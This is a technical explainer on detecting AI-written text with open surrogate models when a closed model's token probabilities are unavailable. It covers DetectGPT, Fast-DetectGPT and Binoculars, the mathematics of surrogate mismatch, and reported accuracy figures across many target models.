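# Detecting AI-written text without access to the generating model: the surrogate mismatch problem and surrogate fine-tuning

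## How does a detector work when it cannot see the generating model's probabilities?

Detectors of AI-written text estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Many rely on the tendency of language models to pick words to which they assign a high probability, whereas people pick improbable words more often. Such a detector runs the passage through a language model, collects the probability of each successive word and combines these probabilities into one score. The obvious choice is the model that wrote the passage, but for much of the text that people worry about, only the company that owns the model can use it this way.

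Suppose a teacher suspects that a commercial chatbot wrote an essay. The chatbot's model is closed, meaning that its owner keeps it on its own servers and sells access to the output. The teacher can instead run an open model, whose weights anyone may download. The detector computes the essay's probabilities with this open model, on the assumption that they are close enough to the closed model's. The model suspected of writing the essay is called the *target model* (many papers write "source model"), and the open model is called the *surrogate model* (also "proxy", "scoring model" or "evaluator"). The surrogate can be tiny. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) used Qwen2-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, to score text from six far larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using a surrogate usually reduces accuracy, but it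 leaves a usable signal.

### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, characters or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes a raw score, a *logit*, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v/\tau}}{\sum_{w} e^{\ell_w/\tau}}$$

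Here $v$ is one candidate token, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. A temperature below 1 makes the likely tokens even more likely. To generate text, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The detector runs the finished text through the model once, without sampling, and records the probability of the token that actually comes next at each position. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, but that product is tiny for all but short texts, so detectors add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token with probability 0.7 adds −0.36 to the sum, and one with probability 0.1 adds −2.30. The closer the total is to zero, the more predictable the text was for that model.

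### White-box and black-box detection

Detection is *white-box* if the detector can get the generating model's token probabilities and *black-box* if it cannot. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) bases the distinction on full or partial access to the logits. White-box detection doesn't require the model's weights. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) counted OpenAI's GPT-3 as white-box because its API returned the log-probability of any text a user sent. According to the paper, most public APIs did this at the time, with ChatGPT a notable exception.

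Detectors now normally lack access to the generating model's probabilities. OpenAI's reference for its chat interface describes an option that returns log-probabilities only for output tokens, the words the model has just generated. A detector needs the probability of each word in an existing essay, given the words before it. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), a study on another subject, needed similar scores and met the same obstacle. Two GPT-4o models supplied log-probabilities for their own first token, but the other closed endpoints in the test either rejected the request or returned nothing usable. Even these partial outputs are not reliably available. *kNNProxy* (2026) notes that OpenAI no longer offers the top-probability outputs on which an earlier detection method relied. On OpenAI's developer forum, users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support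 removed?* report inconsistent support across the GPT-5 series, including an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. A user of Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. These forum posts are individual reports, not company policy, but they all suggest that access is declining.

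"Black-box" covers two different situations, and papers don't always specify which they mean. A teacher may know or guess which chatbot a student used, or the essay may come from any model at all. Yang and colleagues treat the unknown source as the hardest case and the closest to real use. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) includes the unknown source in its definition of black-box detection. *DALD* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) defines it more loosely, as having the generated text but no probabilities. The difference matters for remedies such as fine-tuning a surrogate on the target model's text, because someone has to decide which model's text to collect.

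A surrogate may work because language models resemble one another. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) assumes that they share characteristic features because they all learn from vast amounts of human writing. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that modern models are alike because they have nearly identical components and probably learned in large part from the same crawl of the web. If so, the surrogate only has to rate the target's word choices as more predictable than a person's, and doesn't need to reproduce the target's probabilities.

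### Zero-shot detectors and trained classifiers

A *zero-shot detector* applies a fixed statistic to a model's probabilities and learns nothing from labelled examples. A *trained classifier* learns the distinction from collections of human and machine text; a common recipe is to fine-tune a small text-reading model such as RoBERTa on the two classes. (Watermarking, in which the provider plants a hidden signal in its model's output, is a separate approach that only the provider can put in place.)

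Classifiers do well on text that resembles their training data and often poorly on other text. Mitchell and colleagues found that OpenAI's RoBERTa-based detectors matched the zero-shot method on English news, fell well behind it on biomedical answers and failed altogether on German. Zero-shot detectors avoid that weakness, but they depend on the language model that supplies the probabilities. All the scores below are from zero-shot detectors.

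### From mean log-likelihood to DetectGPT

The simplest score is the mean log-likelihood: add up the log-probabilities of the tokens and divide by their number. A high average suggests a machine. (Perplexity, a term common in this literature, carries the same information. Its logarithm is the mean log-likelihood with the sign reversed, so that high perplexity suggests a person.)

Perplexity alone is unreliable because some subjects are more predictable than others, whoever writes about them. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem, after a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. GPT-4's answer is unremarkable given the request, but the detector has only the answer. Without the request, the pairing of "capybara" and "astrophysicist" is unexpected, and the passage gets a higher perplexity than the average human text. Conversely, a person who continues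 "1, 2, 3" with "4, 5, 6" writes text that looks machine-generated. A better score has to compare the text with a baseline suited to it, and the methods that follow differ mainly in where they get that baseline.

DetectGPT creates its own basis for comparison by rewriting the passage. Mitchell and colleagues hypothesised that a small rewrite of machine text usually lowers its log-probability under the model that wrote it, while a small rewrite of human text may raise or lower it. The procedure masks random two-word spans covering about 15% of the words, then has T5, a model built to fill such gaps, supply replacements. It repeats this about 100 times. The score is the log-probability of the original minus the average log-probability of the copies, divided by the standard deviation across the copies. Mitchell and colleagues interpret the difference, before division, as a measure of curvature.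 It approximates the negative trace of the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability function, so a large value means that the passage sits near a local peak. The method is slow because the scoring model must process every copy. Bao and colleagues measured about 22 hours of computing for DetectGPT on one set of news passages from five models.

### Fast-DetectGPT and conditional probability curvature

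Their own method, Fast-DetectGPT, took about four minutes on the same passages. It leaves the text as it is and compares each token with the other tokens that might have stood in its place. The score, *conditional probability curvature*, is

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\log p(x)$ is the text's log-probability, $\mu$ is the log-probability one would expect if each token were a fresh draw given the actual words before it, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that quantity.

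The detector can use two models. The *sampling model* sets the probability of drawing each alternative token, and the *scoring model* assigns log-probabilities to both the alternatives and the real text. In white-box detection, the target can fill both roles. In their black-box experiments, Bao and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for sampling and GPT-Neo-2.7B for scoring, whichever model had written the text. The formula then uses no probabilities from the target, and both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are calculated from the surrogates' predictions at each point in the passage.

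For example, suppose one model is used for both roles, and at a single position it gives the three possible tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their log-probabilities are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Weighted by probability, these have a mean of $\mu = -0.80$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.70$.

| Token in the text | Probability | Log-probability | Score at this position |
|---|---|---|---|
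| A | 0.7 | −0.36 | +0.63 |
| B | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.15 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.13 |

The most likely token gets a modest positive score, and the unlikely one gets a much larger negative score. If the model had given the three tokens nearly equal probabilities, none of them would have moved the numerator much, which is how the score allows for passages that are hard to predict. To score a whole text, the detector sums the differences $\log p - \mu$ over all positions and divides by the square root of the summed variances $\sigma^2$, rather than averaging the position scores. It can compute both sums exactly by running through the vocabulary at each position, so it needs no random sampling.

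Bao and colleagues found that machine text typically scores around 3 and human text around 0. The formula alone does not explain this gap. If a model draws A, B and C at exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its average score is zero, because $\mu$ is the average over such draws. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, also note that the statistic has a mean of about zero on text from the sampling model. One reason machine text scores higher in practice is that people run models at temperatures below 1. At a temperature of 0.8, which Bao and colleagues used for ChatGPT and GPT-4, the three probabilities become 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07. A token drawn from them scores +0.16 on average against the original values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. These small differences add up in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so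 100 such positions give an expected score of 1.6 and 400 give 3.2. This is also one reason why long texts are easier to classify than short ones. The proof by Zhou and colleagues that machine text outscores human text on average covers only temperatures close to zero, with the target itself as both sampling and scoring model, so the gap seen with a surrogate is an empirical finding.

### The Binoculars ratio

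Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, also uses two models, but its score is a ratio, whereas Fast-DetectGPT subtracts. The two models must share a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because the method compares their predictions token by token. The default pair is Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark built on disaster-related social media posts, describes each model's role. The numerator is the log-perplexity of the text under the "performer" (here Falcon-7B-Instruct). The denominator, the *cross-perplexity*, is the average log-perplexity that the performer would assign to next tokens drawn from the "observer" (Falcon-7B).

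In the notation used above, with the observer as sampling model and the performer as scoring model, the ratio is $\log p(x)/\mu$. Token A in the example would give 0.44 and token C 2.87, so low values indicate a machine. Hans and colleagues set their threshold at 0.901. The capybara passage scores 0.73 and is correctly classified as machine text despite its high perplexity, because its cross-perplexity is also high. Strings of random tokens score around 1.35. The ratio measures how readily a similar language model could have produced the text, which does not always show who wrote it. The US Constitution, for example, scores 0.76, well inside the machine range, because models have largely memorised it.

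Wang and colleagues express both methods in terms of the text's actual log-perplexity and its cross-perplexity, with one method taking the difference and the other the ratio. They also found that the standard $\mu$ corrects for an unknown prompt less well than the capybara example suggests. When a model follows an explicit instruction that the detector isn't given, the cross-perplexity of its text drops while the actual log-perplexity barely changes, which brings the machine scores closer to the human ones.

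### What AUROC and fixed-rate figures hide

Papers in this field mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. A value far below 0.5 means that the score is informative but tends to be higher for human text. For example, Bao and colleagues report 0.27 on ChatGPT text for a rule that treats high average entropy (uncertainty about the next token) as a sign of machine text.

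On text from five open models in the white-box setting, they measured 0.87 for mean log-likelihood, 0.50 for entropy and 0.99 for Fast-DetectGPT, even though Fast-DetectGPT's numerator, with a single model, is just the sum of the other two. This ranking does not hold everywhere. When Wang and colleagues used a small surrogate to score text that recent models had written to instructions, mean log-likelihood averaged 0.77, Binoculars 0.60 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.59.

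AUROC summarises performance over every possible threshold, including those that no one would use. A detector that ranks 2% of machine texts below all human texts but is otherwise perfect has an AUROC of 0.98. So does an otherwise perfect detector that ranks 2% of human texts above all machine texts. A school that tolerates false accusations against 1% of its honest students would catch 98% of machine essays with the first detector and none with the second. Hans and colleagues therefore consider AUROC inadequate on its own, and found that it is often uncorrelated with detection rates when the permitted false positive rate is below 1%.

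The alternative is to report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. The threshold is set so that the detector flags, say, 1% of human texts, and the true positive rate is the share of machine texts it then flags. On stories by ChatGPT, Bao and colleagues report that Fast-DetectGPT catches 87% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 98% at 10%. This measure is closer to what a user wants to know, but the threshold may depend on very few texts. Their test had 150 human stories, so 1% is only one or two stories. The true positive rate also doesn't show what proportion of flagged texts are machine-written, because that depends on how common machine text is. If 50 essays in 1,000 are machine-written, a detector with an 87% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate will flag about 43 of them along with nine or ten essays that students wrote themselves, so nearly one flag in five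 will be wrong.

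## Why does a mismatch between the two models weaken the score?

When the target model scores its own text, it uses the same probabilities it used to generate the tokens. A surrogate's probabilities can differ from these, and depending on where they differ, the gap between machine and human scores can shrink, vanish or change sign.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and divergence

The *entropy* of a distribution $p$ is the average of $-\log p(v)$ over tokens drawn from $p$ itself:

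$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Natural logarithms give it in nats. The probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 from the earlier example have an entropy of 0.80 nats, which is the negative of $\mu$ in that example.

*Cross-entropy* brings in a second distribution. The tokens still come from $p$, but $s$ supplies the log-probabilities:

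$$CE(p, s) = -\sum_v p(v)\log s(v)$$

With the sign reversed, this is the average log-probability that a surrogate $s$ gives to text from another source. It is never smaller than the entropy of $p$. The excess is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

$$D(p\,\|\,s) = CE(p,s) - H(p) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{s(v)}$$

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when $s$ assigns very little probability to tokens that $p$ often produces. It is not symmetric, so $D(p\,\|\,s)$ and $D(s\,\|\,p)$ usually differ.

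### The gap between machine and human scores

Take one position in a text and hold the preceding words fixed. Let $q$ be the distribution from which the target draws the next token, $h$ the distribution of tokens that human writers would put there, and $s$ the surrogate's distribution. The surrogate's log-probability then averages $\sum q \log s$ if the target writes the next token and $\sum h \log s$ if a person does. The expected gap is the difference:

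$$G = \sum_v \big(q(v) - h(v)\big)\log s(v)$$

A token that the target and people use equally often doesn't help the score separate their texts. The separation depends on whether the surrogate gives higher probabilities to the tokens that the target overuses than to the tokens that people overuse, so a surrogate can work without reproducing the target's distribution $q$.

The definitions above turn the same gap into a sum of two differences:

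$$G = \big[H(h) - H(q)\big] + \big[D(h\,\|\,s) - D(q\,\|\,s)\big]$$

The first bracket does not depend on the surrogate, and is positive if human word choice is less predictable than the target's. The second is positive if the surrogate is closer to the target than to people. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, is at some risk of being closer to people, because pretraining lowers its cross-entropy on mostly human writing. If that closeness outweighs the difference in entropy, $G$ is negative and the detector ranks human text as more machine-like than the target's.

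In Fast-DetectGPT's score, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ don't depend on which token comes next. In a shared context $\mu$ therefore cancels and the expected gap is $G/\sigma$, so subtracting $\mu$ can't correct a surrogate that ranks the tokens wrongly. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the problem with biomedical passages written by Llama-3, for which GPT-2's curvature scores had a markedly different distribution from Llama-3's own.

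The shared context is a simplification. Once a machine text and a human text differ by a word, their contexts differ at every later position, and so do $q$, $h$, $s$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The formula explains what happens at each position but does not predict the difference between two finished essays.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the target chooses A, B and C with probabilities $q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, while people choose them with probabilities $h = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$. The differences $q - h$ are +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. If the target scores its own text, so that $s = q$, the gap is

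$$0.3(-0.36) - 0.1(-1.61) - 0.2(-2.30) = 0.51 \text{ nats.}$$

The table compares this with two surrogates.

| Scoring model $s$ | $D(q\,\Vert\,s)$ | $D(h\,\Vert\,s)$ | Gap $G$ | $\sigma$ | $G/\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the target itself | 0 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.12 | −0.22 | 0.36 | −0.61 |

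The surrogate (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) gives A and B the same probability, so the target's preference for A over B no longer affects the score. It still gives C the lowest probability, which preserves some of the gap. The surrogate (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) gives the highest probability to C, the token that people overuse most, and the ranking reverses.

The fall from 0.51 to 0.14 nats exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because the scores also become less spread out. Imagine a text with 25 independent positions of this kind. A normal approximation gives an AUROC of about 0.99 when the target does the scoring, 0.97 with the surrogate (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and 0.01 with (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Longer texts would raise the first two figures and push the last even closer to zero. More text helps only if the gap has the right sign. (Nor does the formula imply that $s = q$ gives the largest possible gap, which matters for explaining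 why fine-tuning works.)

### A reversal with Falcon-7B

*kNNProxy* reports an example, a question about whether the distribution of health care benefits in Kenya meets the principles of universal coverage. With the question included in the context, Falcon-7B gave the human answer a mean log-likelihood of −2.660 and GPT-4's answer −2.705, so a detector using this average would have ranked the human answer as slightly more machine-like. After the method adjusted Falcon's probabilities using text from the kind of model it was meant to detect, the average fell to −3.349 for the human answer but only to −2.994 for GPT-4's, so the same detector would have ranked GPT-4's answer as more machine-like.

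This single pair of answers was chosen to illustrate the method, and the difference of 0.045 nats is small. The wording may also have contributed, since the human answer opens by repeating "the principles of universal coverage" from the question, which makes several tokens easy to predict. But reversals also occur across whole test sets. On DetectRL, a benchmark that includes paraphrased and deliberately altered text, *kNNProxy* reports an AUROC of 0.30 for ordinary Fast-DetectGPT on text from Claude, although the alterations probably explain part of this low score.

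### Instruction and preference tuning

Evidence about the causes of mismatch is uneven. Researchers have measured how missing prompts and sampling settings affect detection. They have also measured how tuning changes token probabilities, but not how much of a surrogate's lost accuracy is due to tuning. The evidence on specialist subjects is partial, and the effect of different tokenizers is still conjecture.

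After learning to predict text, commercial chatbots go through instruction tuning, which uses example answers, and preference tuning, which rewards the kinds of answer that people rate highly. A base surrogate has had neither. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured the resulting difference in open models, for which both versions are available. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 queries, always taking its most probable token, and checked how the base version ranked each of those tokens given the same query and preceding words. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The rest were mostly matters of style, such as "However", "Thank", "Remember", the openings of lists, and refusals. The two versions differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

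*Nudging* (2024) compared base and tuned versions of Llama-2, Gemma-2 and OLMo and found more disagreement where the base model was uncertain. This is a problem for detectors because people and machines also have the most room to differ where several continuations are plausible. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, with a small instruction-tuned model. In its worked example, the two disagreed mostly on stylistic phrases of deliberation, often at the start of a sentence. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that, on reasoning and mathematics tasks, a form of reinforcement learning changed a model's token choices much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

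A few badly predicted tokens can shift the score a lot, because the detector averages logarithms. Suppose a surrogate gives five tokens in a 100-token passage a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1. The mean log-likelihood falls by 0.23 nats, five times the difference between the two answers about Kenya. *kNNProxy* found such outliers in both human and machine text. In one of its tests, treating every log-probability below −7.5 as −7.5 raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.943. In another comparison, with the same correction applied to both surrogates, Falcon-7B-Instruct averaged 0.953 on five commercial models and the base Falcon-7B averaged 0.836, which fits the idea that a tuned surrogate suits tuned targets.

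Tuning can also make detection easier by concentrating the target's choices on fewer tokens, which lowers $H(q)$ and widens the gap. *Assaying the Robustness of Zero-Shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that preference-tuned models were notably easier to detect than others when the generating model did the scoring. Bao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with surrogates. With the same pair of models, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.87 on text from GPT-3 and 0.96 on text from ChatGPT. They speculate that tuning had skewed ChatGPT towards high-probability tokens. But GPT-3 and ChatGPT also received different kinds of prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning.

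### The missing prompt

As in the capybara example, the detector normally lacks the prompt used to generate the text. Without it, even the target would assign the text different probabilities from those it used when generating it. Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024) tested the effect of the missing prompt in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, using news summaries by Llama-2-7B-Chat and 200 human-written news texts. The scoring model was GPT-2 XL, except for Binoculars, which used a pair of small models based on Phi-1.5.

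| Score | AUROC without the prompt | AUROC with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.474 | 0.998 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.819 | 0.958 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.999 |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars lost less than the plain average, as expected of scores that adjust for how predictable a passage is. But the experiment exaggerates the value of the prompt, because Taguchi and colleagues supplied it only for the machine texts. The prompt contained the whole passage to be summarised, and a summary reuses words from its source, so the prompt made the summaries much easier to predict. A fair test would supply a matching prompt for every text, and the improvement would probably be smaller.

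Even a generic prompt can improve detection. *Glimpse* (2024), which estimates a closed model's full distribution from the few probabilities its API returns, tried several hand-written prompts that could precede any passage. With GPT-4 as the scoring model, the best prompt raised detection accuracy from 0.73 to 0.97. GPT-3.5 improved from 0.91 to 0.96, and two base models changed little. The prompts probably helped because a chat model's probabilities are suited to answering someone, and an instruction to write an article makes an essay a more likely continuation. But the benefit depends on the model, since similar prompts in *kNNProxy* added less than 0.01 to the average AUROC of Falcon-7B-Instruct.

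### Temperature and other sampling settings

The target's sampling settings change $q$ without changing the model. In the three-token example, suppose $s$ remains (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) but the target samples at a temperature of 0.5. Its choices concentrate on A, and the gap widens from 0.51 to 0.83 nats. At a temperature of 2, the gap narrows to 0.22 nats. Both changes move the target away from the scoring model, but the lower temperature helps the detector while the higher one harms it.

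Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) measured this on a large scale in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. They generated text with Llama-3.2-3B under 37 sampling settings and scored it with the same model and its instruction-tuned version, so the detector's main model was the generator itself. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.993 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.945 at 0.9 and 0.020 at 1.1. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.947, 0.873 and 0.369 at the same temperatures. A mild repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse earlier tokens, reduced Binoculars' AUROC to 0.071. Some of these settings are unrealistic, because text generated at temperatures above 1 was often nonsense, with an average perplexity of 612 at 1.1, compared with 14 for human text.

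In the same experiment, the size of the mismatch barely predicted its effect on detection. Dubois and colleagues measured the mismatch as the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the distribution the text was sampled from and that of the detector's main model. Its correlation with AUROC was −0.06 for Binoculars and +0.05 for Fast-DetectGPT. Settings that cut off all unlikely tokens change the distribution a lot but produce text that is very easy to detect. The main model's average entropy over the text was a far better predictor, with correlations of −0.91 and −0.94. These results come from changing the sampling settings of a single model, so they don't show that distance is equally uninformative when the target and the surrogate are different models.

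Surrogates also do better on text generated at low temperatures. When Bao and colleagues used fixed surrogates to score text from five open models, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.968 under ordinary sampling and 0.999 at a temperature of 0.8. A benchmark built from low-temperature text can therefore make a poorly matched surrogate look almost perfect.

### Specialist subjects and different tokenizers

Surrogates tend to do worse on biomedical answers than on news or stories. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the surrogate's pretraining data lacked comparable medical text, but did not test this. Some kinds of text are hard to classify even without a mismatch. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to score its own output, DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.913 on stories and 0.555 on Python code. Average token entropy was 3.19 for stories and 2.01 for code. Where syntax or fixed terminology leaves little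 choice, people and machines mostly write the same tokens. The difference $q - h$ is then close to zero, and no reasonable surrogate can produce a large gap.

Results for GPT-3 help to separate the two explanations. With GPT-3 itself as the scoring model, DetectGPT reached 0.84 on both news and biomedical answers. With GPT-Neo-2.7B as the surrogate, it reached 0.85 on news but only 0.70 on biomedical answers. On stories, the figure fell from 0.87 to 0.78. The drop was largest on the specialist subject, which supports the idea of a mismatch in training data. The comparison is approximate because Bao and colleagues took the GPT-3 figures from the original DetectGPT paper and measured the surrogate themselves.

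They also suspect that training data explains why some targets are harder than others. On news by OPT-13B, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.97 with the target as the scoring model and 0.92 with the surrogates. On news by Llama-13B, it fell from 0.95 to 0.73. OPT's training data included the Pile, the text collection both surrogates were trained on, while Llama's data may overlap with it less. But OPT and the surrogates also share GPT-2's basic way of splitting text into tokens, while Llama has its own, so tokenizer differences could also explain these figures.

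A difference in tokenizers could plausibly weaken the score, because the formula for the gap assumes that $q$ and $s$ cover the same set of tokens. Suppose the target writes a long word as one token and the surrogate splits it into three. The surrogate then multiplies three probabilities to score what was a single choice. Its $\mu$ and $\sigma$ also describe the alternatives to each fragment rather than to the whole word. To measure how much this reduces accuracy, researchers would need to compare targets that have different tokenizers but the same training data and tuning.

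## How much accuracy is lost, and does the choice of surrogate matter?

To measure the accuracy lost by using a surrogate, researchers need to know how well detection works with the target model's own probabilities. Open models always provide these, so most direct measurements use open models. Researchers generate text with one model, then score it with that model and with another. The same test was possible with GPT-3, a closed model whose API returned probabilities. On GPT-3's text, Bao and colleagues report an average AUROC for DetectGPT of 0.85 with GPT-3's own probabilities and 0.775 with GPT-Neo as the surrogate. For closed models that don't return these probabilities, such as ChatGPT, researchers can only compare one surrogate with another.

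### Losses on text from open models

Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT with every pairing of generating and scoring model among GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). Each model generated news, Wikipedia-style passages and stories. DetectGPT was most accurate when a model scored its own text. Averaged over the three generating models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better scoring models than GPT-J, the largest of the three.

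Bao and colleagues used GPT-Neo to score text from four other open models. DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.95 when each model scored its own text and 0.85 when GPT-Neo scored it. Fast-DetectGPT's average fell less, from 0.99 to 0.96, with GPT-J for sampling and GPT-Neo for scoring. Some individual losses were much larger, such as DetectGPT's drop from 0.99 to 0.74 on GPT-2's Wikipedia-style passages.

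The same two surrogates did worse on four more models, which Bao and colleagues tested separately. These are the Fast-DetectGPT results for news:

| Target | AUROC with the target's own probabilities | AUROC with the surrogates | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 0.972 | 0.921 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.989 | 0.889 | 0.10 |
| Llama-13B | 0.947 | 0.731 | 0.22 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.935 | 0.697 | 0.24 |

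The loss also depends on what the target is writing. On stories, the figure for Llama-2-13B fell only from 0.994 to 0.909.

*Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences* (2024) covers 11 open target models. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.98 with the targets' own probabilities and 0.85 with GPT-J as both sampling and scoring model. The comparison is approximate because one of the three datasets differed between the two tests. The loss was between 0.10 and 0.16 for ten of the targets, but less than 0.01 for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B's text was exceptionally easy to detect, as mean log-likelihood under GPT-J had an AUROC of 0.996 on it, compared with 0.62 to 0.74 on the other ten. If a target's word choices are that predictable, even a poorly matched surrogate will give them high probabilities, so a small loss doesn't prove that the two models are alike.

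### The case for smaller surrogates

GPT-J's poor result in the first of these experiments fits a broader finding by Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023). *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* tested 23 surrogates, with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on text from 15 models. Each test pool held 300 human passages and 300 machine continuations of their first 20 tokens, and the score was DetectGPT's difference between a passage and its rewrites. The best fully trained surrogate, OPT-125M, was one of the smallest. It averaged 0.92, 0.07 below what the targets achieved on their own text, while OPT-6.7B, from the same family, averaged 0.46. On ChatGPT's text, OPT-125M reached 0.81, OPT-6.7B 0.58 and GPT-J 0.45, which is slightly worse than guessing.

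Mireshghallah and colleagues compared how OPT models of different sizes scored the same texts. OPT-125M consistently gave machine text a higher log-likelihood and a higher curvature than human text. OPT-6.7B assigned higher probabilities overall, especially to human text, so most machine text scored no higher than human text. In general, a surrogate gave high curvature to text from models of its own size or larger, but not to text from smaller ones, so a small surrogate works for more target models.

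The amount of training had a similar effect. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared checkpoints of the Pythia models and found that the final one, after 143,000 training steps, was consistently the worst detector, while one from the middle of training was the best. They suggest that a model fits its training data more tightly the longer it trains, and so gives high scores to a narrower range of text. This agrees with the formula for the gap between machine and human scores. As a surrogate gets closer to human writing, the gap shrinks unless the surrogate also gets closer to the target by at least as much, so a small surrogate may work because it models human writing poorly.

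The experiment has limits. ChatGPT was the only target with instruction tuning, no surrogate had any, and every result depends on DetectGPT's rewriting procedure. Bao and colleagues found a much weaker effect of size on GPT-3's text, though over a narrower range of sizes:

| Scoring model | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.755 | 0.875 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 0.775 | 0.870 |
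| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.752 | 0.852 |

The ranking of the surrogates also changed with the subject. For Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-J was the best of the three on stories, GPT-Neo on news and GPT-2 on biomedical answers.

Later work on instruction-tuned targets doesn't confirm the rule that smaller surrogates work better. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that larger surrogates generally improved Fast-DetectGPT and a related method on text from OpenAI's GPT-5-chat, especially when Qwen3-32B replaced a 14-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model had been fine-tuned on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so size was not the only difference. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a detector that measures how a text's perplexity changes when its parts are shuffled, tended to do worse on edited and multilingual text with GPT-2 than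 with the larger GPT-Neo. Those two models also differ in training data.

Other results are mixed. They show that a small surrogate can work well, but that parameter count does not predict which surrogates will. The detector in *RepreGuard* (2025) uses a surrogate's internal activations instead of its probabilities. Its best surrogate was Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.947, but Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, reached 0.941 and beat most of the 7-billion-parameter models. *kNNProxy* compared four base surrogates on five commercial models, after correcting each surrogate with text from GPT-4. GPT-Neo, the smallest, scored highest at 0.941, followed by Llama-2-7B at 0.924 and Llama-3.1-8B at 0.913. Falcon-7B scored lowest at 0.836, although it is smaller than Llama-3.1-8B.

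### Text from eight commercial models

The same paper shows how detectors perform on closed models with their standard surrogates, before any correction. Its Mix8 test set has 900 human texts and 3,600 machine texts. Mean log-likelihood is computed with GPT-Neo, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars use their usual pairs of models.

| Target | Mean log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
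| GPT-3.5 | 0.907 | 0.949 | 0.994 |
| GPT-4 | 0.769 | 0.900 | 0.981 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.866 | 0.926 | 0.981 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.903 | 0.947 | 0.986 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.742 | 0.807 | 0.920 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.676 | 0.854 | 0.966 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.762 | 0.810 | 0.971 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.839 | 0.955 | 0.990 |
| Average | 0.808 | 0.893 | 0.974 |

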